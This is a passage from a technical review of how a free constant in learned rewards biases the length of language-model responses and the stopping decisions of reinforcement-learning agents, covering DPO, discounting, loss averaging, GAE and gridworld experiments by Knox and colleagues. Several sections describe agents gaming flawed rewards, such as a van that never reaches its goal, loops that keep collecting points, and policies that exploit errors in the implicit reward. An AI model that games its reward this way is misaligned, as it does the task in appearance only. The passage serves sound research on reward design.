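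They call the method imperfect. It assumes that people treat time after the end as worth nothing, which is not information the comparisons contain. If finishing frees an agent to do something useful, raters may value that time above zero. Other common ways of setting the level, such as normalising the rewards or penalising large outputs, also favour some policies over others. Knox and colleagues criticise earlier papers for not discussing their assumptions.

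The remaining remedy rewards changes in a score instead of the score itself. Let Φ₀ be a model's score for the prompt alone and Φ_t its score for the text after step t. Paying Φ_t − Φ_(t−1) at each step gives the total

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T − Φ₀

When each sentence is rewarded by the change in score, the intermediate scores cancel and the total is the final score minus the prompt's score. Suppose the prompt scores 0.5 and the text scores 1.0, 1.6, 1.4 and 2.0 after successive sentences. The rewards are 0.5, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.5. Adding 10 to every score, including the prompt's, changes none of these rewards. Using the raw scores as rewards would give a total of 6 before the shift and 46 after it, and the shift would add 10 more points for each further sentence. Rewarding differences still favours length if the final score does.

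*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) builds its sentence rewards from such differences and combines them in a weighted sum. Its result was above the 44.0% of an ordinary response-level model, but fell to 40.1% when raw scores replaced the differences and an average replaced the weighted sum. The comparison makes both changes at once, so it does not isolate the effect of length.

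The idea goes back to potential-based shaping, a way of giving an agent hints without changing its goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a designer can choose any function of the state, called a potential, and add its change at each step to the reward without changing the best policy. Without discounting, these additions sum to the potential at the end of the episode minus the potential at the start, so they don't favour any response over another if the potential is the same at every possible ending.

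A per-token offset fails this condition. Adding c at every token corresponds to a potential that rises by c per token and reaches cT after T tokens. Returning the potential to a common final value would require subtracting cT at the end token, which the usual offset does not do. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling by a positive factor, can make the best policy worse in some task unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

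Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when the whole response is a single step, shaping amounts to adding a function of the prompt. This function is the prompt-dependent offset b(x).

### Direct preference optimization

The implicit reward in DPO is β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). It omits the term β · log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt and so cancels from every comparison. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one per token.

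This sum has no free per-token constant. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one at each position, so the policy cannot raise them all together. The sum can still grow with length because it includes only the tokens in the response. On responses generated by the policy, the expected log-ratio at each token is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token probabilities. This is never negative, so the implicit reward tends to rise with length on these responses, while it tends to fall with length on responses generated by the reference model.

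Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how well response length explains the variance in the implicit reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human comparisons, of dialogues and of summaries of Reddit posts. Length explained little or none of the variance on responses in the training data, but 30–46% on the trained model's own responses.

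Park and colleagues interpret the contrast as a failure to generalise, in which the policy exploits errors in the implicit reward on text unlike the training data. Some correlation would appear even without such errors, because the expected log-ratio on the policy's own text is positive wherever the policy differs from the reference model. We therefore cannot tell from the share of variance alone how strongly training favoured length.

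The response lengths are more direct evidence. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens in the dialogue data and rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average. Smaller values of β gave longer answers, as expected if a constant reward c per token enters the best policy as c/β.

The implicit reward's growth with length also matters when people use it to rank responses. *LaSeR* (2025) tracked the reward through 32 solutions that a reasoning model wrote for one competition mathematics problem. It rose with the number of tokens in every solution, and longer solutions tended to end with higher rewards. Since wrong solutions are generally longer than correct ones, *LaSeR* concludes that the implicit reward is unreliable for judging which solution is better.

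*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the implicit reward to pick winners and losers among a model's own responses, then runs another round of DPO on those pairs. The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. With a suitable penalty proportional to length subtracted from the reward, the winners were on average 21 characters shorter. Without the penalty, each round would train the next model toward longer responses.

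Park and colleagues add a similar term, α · (T_c − T_r), to the gap between the implicit rewards in the training loss, where T_c and T_r are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The term accounts for part of the raters' preference for length, so the policy no longer has to reproduce that part. The resulting models wrote answers much closer in length to those of the model before DPO. According to Lamparth and colleagues, length still explained 19–37% of the variance on the policy's own responses in 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty. A correlation that persists after answers get shorter is consistent with the token-by-token climb described above.

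*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues, with a proof, that the optimisation itself, not only the data, is sensitive to length. Its modified algorithm separates the part of a response's likelihood that reflects verbosity from the rest. This shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance.

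## Theory: how discounting, cut-off penalties and loss averaging bring the constant back

In the standard pipeline, the constant cancels because every response receives it once, in full, and with the same weight in the update. Several common design choices break one of these conditions, even when each response gets only one reward, given at the end. The constant can then make responses longer or shorter, depending on its sign.

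### Discounting

Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor γ < 1 for every step of delay, so a terminal reward of r after T tokens counts as γ^T · r. (Some papers use T − 1, which makes almost no difference.) An offset c therefore adds γ^T · c, which depends on length. With γ = 0.999, an offset of +2 is worth 1.81 after 100 tokens and 1.21 after 500, which favours the short response by 0.60. An offset of −2 favours the long response by the same amount.

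This can change which response wins. Suppose a 100-token response scores 1 and a 500-token response scores 1.5:

| Offset | Discounted total, 100 tokens | Discounted total, 500 tokens | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.91 | Long, barely |
| +2 | 2.71 | 2.12 | Short |
| −2 | −0.90 | −0.30 | Long |

When γ is close to 1, the offset acts at first like a per-token offset of −(1 − γ) · c, which is −0.002 for γ = 0.999 and c = +2. The earlier small model has a 1% chance of ending its response at every token, and all its responses are equally good. With β = 0.1, an offset of +2 shortens the average response under the best policy from 100 tokens to about 35, and an offset of −2 lengthens it to about 740. A constant per-token offset of +0.002 would push responses to the length limit, but here the growth stops earlier because even an endless response avoids a penalty of only 2.

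The effect occurs only when episodes can vary in length. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that discounting a terminal reward makes no difference when all episodes have the same length. If episodes can end early, discounting favours earlier success.

Language model training normally avoids the problem by not discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls values of γ below 1 a largely unexplored way to control length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that discounting may return as models learn to act over many real steps, such as running code and browsing the web.

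*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) used discounting to shorten answers to maths problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Discounting leaves a reward of 0 unchanged, so only correct answers gained from being short. The paper proves that, within a finite set of policies, a γ close enough to 1 selects the policies with the highest chance of success and, among those, the ones with the shortest correct responses.

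The discount factor γ must be close enough to 1 for a slower, more accurate policy to earn more than a faster, less accurate one. With γ = 0.999, a policy that is always right after 500 tokens earns 0.61, while one that is right 70% of the time after 100 tokens earns 0.63. With γ = 0.9999, they earn 0.95 and 0.69.

The team trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting. With discounting, the average response of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school problems fell from 218 to 170 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 91%. On competition problems, the average response of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 1,264 to 800 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 19%. For each model, the team reported the discounted setting that gave the shortest responses without falling behind in training accuracy. Stronger discounting could reduce accuracy.

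These results depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Without discounting, rewards of 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0. With discounting, the reward for a wrong answer is −0.90 after 100 tokens and −0.61 after 500, while a correct answer earns 0 at any length. Training would then favour longer wrong answers over shorter ones and put no pressure on correct answers to be short.

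Ayoub and colleagues also gave a separate reward for correct formatting, which they did not discount, to preserve the incentive for well-structured answers. Once nearly every response earns such a reward, it works like a positive offset, and discounting it would favour short answers whether or not they were correct. According to the paper, some popular training frameworks that allow discounting apply it to both rewards.

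### Multiplying the score by a length factor

Discounting and similar length penalties multiply the reward by a factor that falls with length. Suppose the factor is 1 for a short response and 0.5 for a long one. If both responses have a reward of 2, the penalty leaves them with 2 and 1, so the short one scores higher. If both have a reward of −2, they get −2 and −1, so the long one scores higher. Subtracting a constant large enough to make positive rewards negative therefore makes the penalty favor longer responses.

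Designs for reasoning models often avoid this by fixing wrong answers at zero. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one by Arora and Zanette:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) · (1 − α · f)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and f rises from 0 to 1 as a response gets longer relative to correct responses to the same prompt. With α = 0.5, a correct response of average length earns 0.75, and one that is two standard deviations longer earns 0.56. Wrong answers earn 0 at any length. If correct answers scored 0 and wrong ones −1 before the penalty, wrong answers of these lengths would earn −0.75 and −0.56, so the formula would favor longer wrong answers.

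*HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies a correctness reward of 1 or 0 by a length factor. Its length budget is the median length of the correct responses in each group. Correct responses up to about 87% of the budget earn the full reward of 1, and longer ones still below the budget earn between 0.8 and 1. Correct responses at or above the budget earn 0, as do wrong responses.

The team trained three Qwen models with 9 to 122 billion parameters on maths problems and tested them on maths, science, coding and instruction following. Responses became 19–46% shorter, and average accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. The design has no free constant because zero always means that a response is wrong or too long.

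A reward model's scores have no fixed zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proposes multiplying rewards by a length factor, both for continuous rewards and for rewards of 0 or 1, and describes the method as suitable for any reward scale. Doubling all the scores preserves the order of the products, but adding a constant to them can change it. A designer therefore needs to set the zero point of a reward model's scores before applying a length factor.

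### A fixed score for unfinished responses

Every training run has a length limit, and some responses reach it before producing an end token. The reward model's output is unreliable for these responses because its training loss covered only the output at the end token. Huang and colleagues therefore gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that had no end token within 53 tokens. They call this the "EOS trick" and also expected it to discourage overlong summaries.

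Whether −1 is a punishment depends on the scores of finished responses. An offset c changes those scores, but the −1 stays where it is. Suppose a prompt gets eight responses, seven finished ones with equal scores and one that reached the limit:

| Score of each finished response | Group average | Advantage of a finished response | Advantage of the unfinished response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
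| −5 | −4.5 | −0.5 | +3.5 |

In the first row, training makes the unfinished response less likely. In the second, the same −1 is the best score in the group, so the model learns to keep writing until the limit. Subtracting the group average does not remove c, because c is added to only seven of the eight scores. A large positive offset makes the −1 a severe penalty, which favours responses short enough to finish well within the limit.

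In the formula for the best policy, c multiplies the weight of every finished response by exp(c/β) and leaves the weight of unfinished ones unchanged. With β = 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, lowering all the reward model's scores by just 0.1 divides the odds of finishing by about 7.

Their reward models gave human-written summaries an average score of 0, so the −1 for an unfinished summary was one point below the human average. But the language model's summaries sometimes scored lower than that. For one Reddit post, the paper reports scores of −3.4 for the model before reinforcement learning, −1.7 for the human summary and 2.9 for the model afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model would therefore have scored higher on that post by never finishing its summary.

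The trained models still learned to end their summaries. One likely reason is that they rarely ran past the limit, having first imitated human summaries that all fit within it. Once finished summaries scored above −1, the penalty worked as intended. A penalty defined relative to the other scores, such as one point below the lowest finished response in the batch, would work for any value of c because it would shift with c.

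### Averaging the loss over each response's tokens

The next departure concerns the loss and not the reward. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the policy gradient uses the whole sum. Many implementations instead take the average over the tokens, which multiplies each response's contribution by 1/T. If every response has the same advantage c, the average update is then

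E[ c · (1/T) · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = c · Σ ∇π(y | x) / T = c · ∇E[1/T]

Without the factor 1/T, the last expression would be c · ∇1, which is zero. The factor makes training increase c · E[1/T], so a positive c favours short responses and a negative c favours long ones.

The same steps with an ordinary reward r show that training increases E[r/T], the reward per token, instead of E[r]. The table applies this to the earlier example of a 100-token response and a better 300-token one, where positive updates make the long response more likely:

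| Rewards (short, long) | Baseline | Average update, loss summed over tokens | Average update, loss averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | none | +0.21 | −0.0007 |
| 11, 12 | none | +0.21 | −0.0147 |
| −9, −8 | none | +0.21 | +0.0133 |
| 1, 2 | 1.3 | +0.21 | +0.0011 |

A higher learning rate can offset the smaller size of the averaged updates, but not a change in their sign. With rewards of 1 and 2, averaging makes the better, longer response less likely because it earns less per token. Raising both rewards by 10 strengthens the push towards the short response, and lowering them by 10 reverses it. Subtracting a baseline therefore changes the average update as well as reducing noise.

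In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this averaging in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the PPO formula they used for comparison does not divide by response length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares three ways to combine token losses, using responses of 4 and 7 tokens with equal advantages. Averaging within each response gives every token of the short response a gradient of 0.25 and every token of the long one 0.14. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch gives every token 0.18, and dividing by a fixed maximum length gives every token 0.14.

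Only the fixed divisor removes the bias completely. The batch total still depends on the sampled lengths, although this matters little in large batches. In a batch of one response, dividing by the batch total is the same as averaging within the response.

### What remains after group averaging

GRPO averages the loss within each response, but subtracting the group's average reward has already removed c by then.

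The division still affects responses with different rewards. Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong responses, and each pair contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 300. The correct responses have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1:

| Response | Weight per token |
|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0100 |
| Correct, 300 tokens | +0.0033 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.0033 |

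Training reinforces short correct responses more than long ones and discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this helps explain why responses grew longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. Many researchers took that growth as a sign of better reasoning.

Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that divides the loss by a constant instead of the response length and drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on maths problems with a reward of 1 or 0. Its responses got longer with both methods, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter. Since it changes both divisions at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of length averaging.

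Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, reject this explanation. They point out that a longer response adds terms to the sum and also increases the divisor, so dividing by length does not simply shrink the loss. They also prove that when the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of the end token reduces the loss, which encourages the model to continue.

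The proof covers only the last token and holds the earlier ones fixed. A negative advantage also makes the earlier tokens less likely, each of which continued the response. In the small model with a 1% chance of stopping, suppose one weight controls that chance. Its gradient is +0.99 for the end token and −0.01 for each token before it. In a 100-token response, the contributions of the 99 earlier tokens exactly cancel that of the end token, and the average total over responses of all lengths is zero.

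Dividing by T gives short responses more weight, so the average gradient becomes +0.037 instead of zero. A constant negative advantage then makes stopping less likely, but only because of this division, which Liu and colleagues identified.

Both papers nevertheless predict that GRPO makes correct responses shorter and wrong ones longer. When Fatemi and colleagues compare two correct responses of different lengths, their result depends on the ratio of the lengths, which comes from the same division. They also object that removing the divisor makes the loss thousands of times larger. Liu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum length.

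*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias minor in GRPO because updates from correct and wrong responses generally balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens and so excludes many more tokens from the update.

Without this balance, a constant returns. Advantages are all positive if training uses only correct responses and all negative if it uses only wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that length averaging favours short responses in the first case and long ones in the second. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when the model learned from both correct and wrong responses than when it learned from correct ones alone.

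### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually computes a separate advantage for each token with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Let V(s_t) be the critic's prediction of future reward before token t. With γ = 1, GAE first measures how much each token changes the outlook:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

It then adds up the present and later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token:

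A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_(t+1) + λ² · δ_(t+2) + …

With a terminal reward r, the last change is R = r − V, where V is the critic's prediction just before the end token. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the end token gets all of R, a token 20 places earlier gets 36% of it, and one 100 places earlier gets less than 1%.

Fatemi and colleagues use this to argue that PPO itself lengthens responses with negative rewards. Their Theorem 1 assumes a terminal reward, a loss averaged over the T tokens, and a critic whose predictions change by at most ε from one token to the next. It also assumes that R has the same sign as r. The average loss is then proportional to

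−R / ( T · (1 − λ) ), with an error of order ε / (1 − λ), if λ < 1

−R, with an error of order ε · T / 2, if λ = 1

For R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, the main term is about 0.1 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000. The longer response has the lower loss, and the paper concludes that PPO favours it. With R = +0.5, the values are −0.1 and −0.01, so the shorter response has the lower loss.

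The error term can be larger than the main term. At λ = 0.95 it is of order 20ε, so at 1,000 tokens the main term is sure to dominate only if neighbouring predictions differ by less than about 0.0005.

A lower loss for longer responses also does not in itself push the policy towards length, because PPO changes token probabilities according to their advantages rather than choosing the response with the lowest loss. At λ = 1, for example, the main term of the loss is −R at every length. But if the critic makes the same prediction everywhere, every token has an advantage of R, and averaging the loss over tokens pushes the policy to increase R · E[1/T]. This favours long responses when R is negative.

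For λ below 1, the theorem's conclusion can still be right, for a different reason. Suppose every response earns −0.5 and the critic predicts 0 everywhere. Ending the response then has an advantage of −0.5. Continuing has a less negative advantage because the critic still predicts 0 at the next token, and GAE passes only part of the later error back to earlier tokens. In the small model with a 1% chance of stopping and λ = 0.95, the average gradient on the stopping weight is about 0.83 · R, compared with zero at λ = 1. This makes stopping less likely when R is negative, even if the implementation sums the loss.

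### A constant reward on four unsolvable problems

Fatemi and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly isolates the effect of an offset. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved despite many attempts. Every response earned −0.5, so the reward itself did not favour long answers.

Responses still got longer, and the loss fell as they grew. The paper presents this correlation as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. But the loss would also fall if the critic gradually learned to predict −0.5, whatever happened to length. The growth itself is better evidence that the constant mattered, although the run combined GAE with a loss averaged over tokens, and either could have caused the growth. A matching run with a constant reward of +0.5 would be a useful check, since responses should shrink under either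 mechanism.

Both mechanisms also stop once the critic has learned the constant. Fatemi and colleagues argue in an appendix that the critic never learns it, because its predictions start near zero and a penalty for moving away from its previous predictions holds them at a point between zero and the reward.

Such a penalty slows learning but does not stop it, because the previous predictions move too. If the critic closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each update, an error of 0.5 shrinks to less than 0.003 after 50 updates. Some error would remain only if the penalty always pulled the critic towards its original predictions.

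The critic can still learn slowly when responses are long. PPO usually trains it on targets that also come from GAE, and with λ = 0.95 an error at the end has little direct effect on predictions hundreds of tokens earlier. Many implementations also divide advantages by their standard deviation, which can keep the pressure toward longer responses strong after the critic's error has become small. The constant may therefore lengthen responses for a considerable part of training, even though its effect should eventually disappear.

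Fatemi and colleagues also ran GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems. Rewards were equal within every group, so all the advantages were zero, yet responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty, but a model that still matches its reference has no penalty at any length, so something else must first have moved the model away from the reference. The result fits the prediction that group averaging removes the constant's pressure towards longer responses, but it also shows that length can change for other reasons when the reward carries no information.

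The critic's starting point also matters. Huang and colleagues initialised theirs as a copy of the reward model, whose outputs before the end token are almost always negative. R can then be positive even when r is negative, which breaks the theorem's assumption about signs and initially favours stopping. Copying the reward model also helps because a constant in its output layer raises the critic's predictions and the reward by the same amount, so it cancels from R at the first update.

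## Experiments in gridworlds where episodes can end early

In theory, adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse an agent's decision about when to stop. To measure how much a wrong constant hurts performance, experimenters need a task whose true reward they know. Knox and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time.

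### The delivery task

In the main task of the 2022 study, a delivery van drives on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Every other move loses 1 point on plain road or 2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin, which adds 1 point at each visit, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1 more. From every square, the best plan is to drive to the destination.

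Suppose a learned reward function gets all this right but adds a constant c at every step. Once c exceeds 1, the van does best by never arriving, as in the earlier grid example. A very negative c is also harmful. Take a van that is ten plain-road moves from the destination and one move from a sheep. Driving to the destination earns 41 points, and crashing into the sheep loses 50. Adding the constant makes these totals 41 + 10c and −50 + c, so crashing is better once c falls below about −10.

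Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They taught participants the rules, with points expressed as dollars, and asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. They discarded the answers of 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

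The first round of collection produced 1,437 answers, but the two segments in each pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so the answers contained no information about the constant c. The team fitted one reward function with the usual sum-of-rewards model and another with the regret model, which assumes that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They then computed the best policy for each function and scored it with the true rewards, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. The regret model's policy scored 0.999, while the sum-of-rewards model's policy scored −12.7.

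The best possible return in this task is a few dozen points, so a score of −12.7 means that the van did several hundred points worse than random driving. A crash subtracts 50 points only once, so the van must have kept driving to lose that much, which shows that the constant c was too high.

Before working out the theory, the team suspected that the comparisons did not show whether an extra move was good or bad. In a second round, they therefore made shortened copies of segments that ended at the destination or a sheep. Each copy left out the first one or two moves but kept the same number of zero-reward steps after the ending, so the original and its copies collect c a different number of times.

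With the second round included, the sum-of-rewards model always produced a near-optimal policy (a score above 0.9) when it had about 180 preferences or more. Removing only the pairs with early endings brought its score back to −12.7. The regret model stayed at 0.999, so the remaining data still contained enough information for that model to learn the task.

The human data cover only one map, but simulated raters gave a similar result on 100 random maps. The sum-of-rewards model did worse when the training data left out segments that ended early, while the regret model did not. Each model learned from simulated raters who chose according to that model, so the difference cannot come from a wrong theory of how raters choose. With early endings included and 3,000 preferences per map, the sum-of-rewards model was near-optimal on 91 maps and the regret model on 96.

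Longer segments also helped the sum-of-rewards model, especially when the simulated raters made no errors. This may be because a random walk of 20 moves is more likely to end early than a walk of three, so the comparisons would contain more information about c.

### One set of scores, two agents

People's choices in the delivery study matched regret more closely than summed reward, but designers usually fit the sum-of-rewards model. In the 2023 study, Knox and colleagues simulated this mismatch. The scores learned this way approximate the optimal advantage.

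Two kinds of agent used the same learned scores. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest score on its current square. A planning agent treats the scores as rewards and maximises their total over the episode, as reinforcement learning does.

Suppose a move towards the goal scores 0 and a move away scores −2. Adding 3 to every score makes them 3 and 1. The greedy agent, which considers only the next score, still heads for the goal. The planning agent, which considers the total, never finishes, because stepping forward and back now earns 4 points each time instead of losing 2. Since the constant cannot affect the greedy agent, comparing the two agents shows how much the constant harms the planning agent.

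The first comparison used 30 random maps and three-step segments with random moves. One version of the training data included segments that ended early, followed by steps with zero reward. The other version replaced every such segment with a new one. The planning agent performed poorly without the early endings. Including them improved its performance significantly at every training-set size except the smallest, 300 preferences. The greedy agent did about equally well with both versions.

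In the caption under the plot of these results, Knox and colleagues credit the improvement to the greedy agent instead. But in the main text they write that the extra steps did not noticeably affect the greedy agent, and in an appendix they attribute the poor performance to the planning agent. On their conference poster, they also warn of "catastrophically poor" performance when the learned scores serve as rewards. They almost certainly swapped the two agents' names in the caption, since adding a constant cannot change which action scores highest.

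The highest score in each state is 0 for a true optimal advantage. Including early endings moved the highest learned scores closer to 0 at every training-set size, with larger shifts for larger training sets, but they did not reach 0.

Subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state makes the state's maximum 0. On 90 small maps, this removed every difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because it could change the best policy if the raters had judged by summed reward.

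Treating the advantage as a reward can even speed up learning if the zero point is suitable. On 100 maps, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, needed less experience with the learned scores than with the true rewards. The scores already reflect the long-term consequences of each action, so the agent has less to learn.

### When going in circles pays

A planning agent that can return to an earlier square will repeat that loop forever if its total score is positive. If every possible loop has a negative total score, the agent will eventually end the episode. Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that the total score of the best loop would determine which agent did better.

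A short calculation shows how the constant enters. With certain outcomes, the optimal advantage of a move is

A* = r + V*(next state) − V*(current state)

where r is the true reward and V* is the most the agent can still earn. Around a loop the V* terms cancel, because the agent finishes where it started, and only the true rewards remain. If every move costs 1 point, a loop of k moves has a total of −k. Adding c to every score changes this to k(c − 1), so every loop becomes profitable once c exceeds 1, whatever its length.

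To test the prediction, the team used 90 tiny maps, each three or five squares high and one or two wide. On 60 of them, the best policy ends the episode. On the other 30, each ordinary move earns 1 point and the best policy is to continue forever. The team trained on 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, with segments of one or two steps and with error-free or noisy simulated raters, for a total of 1,080 runs.

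| Total score of the best loop | What the planning agent does | Maps where ending is best | Maps where continuing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Never ends the episode | Greedy agent does as well or better | Planning agent does as well or better |
| Negative | Ends the episode | Planning agent does as well or better | Greedy agent does as well or better |

The two agents earned different returns in 75 runs, and 73 of these matched the prediction. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal and the gap was small. (The table of predictions in the paper lists the agents the other way round, which contradicts the reasoning beside it and looks like the same swap as in the caption.)

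The agents earned the same reward in the other 1,005 runs, but the planning agent may still have been biased in many of them, because a bias towards ending the episode does not reduce reward on a map where ending it is the right choice. The runs also do not fully isolate the effect of the constant, because the learned scores contain errors that vary from square to square, and these errors can also reward an agent for moving in a loop.

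Knox and colleagues had not worked out what determines whether the best loop under a learned reward function has positive or negative total reward, so a designer cannot predict this from the training set-up. They warn that training often introduces an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode, even when the data include steps after the end.

### Removing the choice to end

Early work on preference learning avoided the problem by preventing the agent from ending an episode. Christiano and colleagues did this in both of their sets of tasks in 2017. Their simulated robots would normally have ended an episode by falling over, but they replaced that rule with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the agent had to learn from comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that play appeared to be one continuous episode.

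They gave a different reason for these changes. Ending the episode when a robot falls gives the agent information about the task, and the team wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance. *imitation* (2022), which describes a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, likewise recommends avoiding variable-horizon tasks when testing algorithms. According to the library's documentation, such tests can be "deeply misleading" because people design the ending rules by hand for each task.

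The documentation's examples show how this concern relates to the free constant, which alone can make an algorithm look successful or useless. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls. A reward of +1 at every step is enough to teach balancing, even if the reward model has learned nothing from its comparisons. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, and a reward of −1 at every step is enough to teach the agent to get there. With the signs reversed, the CartPole agent would drop the pole and the MountainCar agent would avoid the hilltop.

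Because their episodes had a fixed length, Christiano and colleagues could normalise rewards to a mean of zero without favouring longer or shorter episodes. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths became common partly because the sum-of-rewards model performed poorly in tasks where episode length varies.

Agents can still stall for reasons other than the constant. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The constant cannot explain this, because the agent had no way to end the episode. It stalled because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

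### From gridworlds to language models

The gridworld results are strong evidence that the level of the rewards can reverse a decision to stop, but they do not show how large the effect would be in a language model. In most of these experiments the agent followed the computed best policy for the learned rewards, so it could exploit even a small net reward from going in circles. It also had no KL penalty. Apart from the delivery data, all the preferences came from simulated raters, and the main tests used segments of one to three steps, not whole responses of different lengths.

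The usual training of language models also differs in how it applies the reward. Knox and colleagues treat a complete response as one action, so the constant cannot change which response scores highest, just as it cannot affect the greedy agent. They regard the model's choice of one token at a time as a way of finding a good response.

Training each turn of a conversation separately is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because an early response can affect later turns. In their conference slides, Knox and colleagues suggest that raters judge by regret and that engineers unknowingly apply the regret model. The scores would then be optimal advantages, which already take later turns into account, so choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn would be correct. None of their experiments involved a language model, so this is a hypothesis.

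Knox and colleagues conclude the 2023 paper by stressing that an arbitrary bias toward or against ending an episode matters because RLHF is the main safeguard for language models. As they describe the usual training, that warning applies when rewards are summed over several steps or turns, not when each response gets a single score.

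## Experiments training language models on step-by-step rewards

Several teams have trained language models on rewards summed over tokens, phrases or reasoning steps. Theory predicts that a constant in such rewards can change response length, and in many of these runs answers became much longer or shorter. But no team varied only the constant, so the evidence for its role comes from comparing how each reward was built with what the model learned to write.

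### Four ways to set the zero of phrase rewards

Yin and colleagues fitted their reward model to preference comparisons using the average of each response's phrase rewards, then used the sum of those rewards in PPO. Comparing averages does not determine the constant, and summing adds it once per phrase unless normalisation removes it first. To test the normalisation, they trained Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, with four treatments of the phrase rewards. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

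| Treatment of phrase rewards | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 2,446 | 24.1% | 19.6% |
| Mean and standard deviation of all phrases | 2,420 | 22.1% | 17.3% |
| Mean and standard deviation of last phrases only | 2,551 | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Mean and standard deviation for the phrase's position | 2,257 | 34.5% | 31.1% |

Before PPO, the model's answers averaged 1,473 characters and won 14.4% of comparisons.

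The position-based treatment, which the paper calls location-aware, gives each phrase a position p between 0 and 1, equal to its place in the response divided by the number of phrases. Yin and colleagues scored the phrases in 60,000 examples from the comparison data and fitted a line to the average score at each position:

Mean(p) = w · log(p) + b

They fitted the standard deviation in the same way. During PPO, they subtracted Mean(p) from each phrase's score and divided by the standard deviation at p. They normalized by position because responses often open with greetings and similar phrases, which contain little information and so score low. Subtracting the overall mean makes these phrases' scores clearly negative, so training discourages them and produces what the paper calls an "impolite LM". Subtracting Mean(p) instead compares an opening phrase with other opening phrases.

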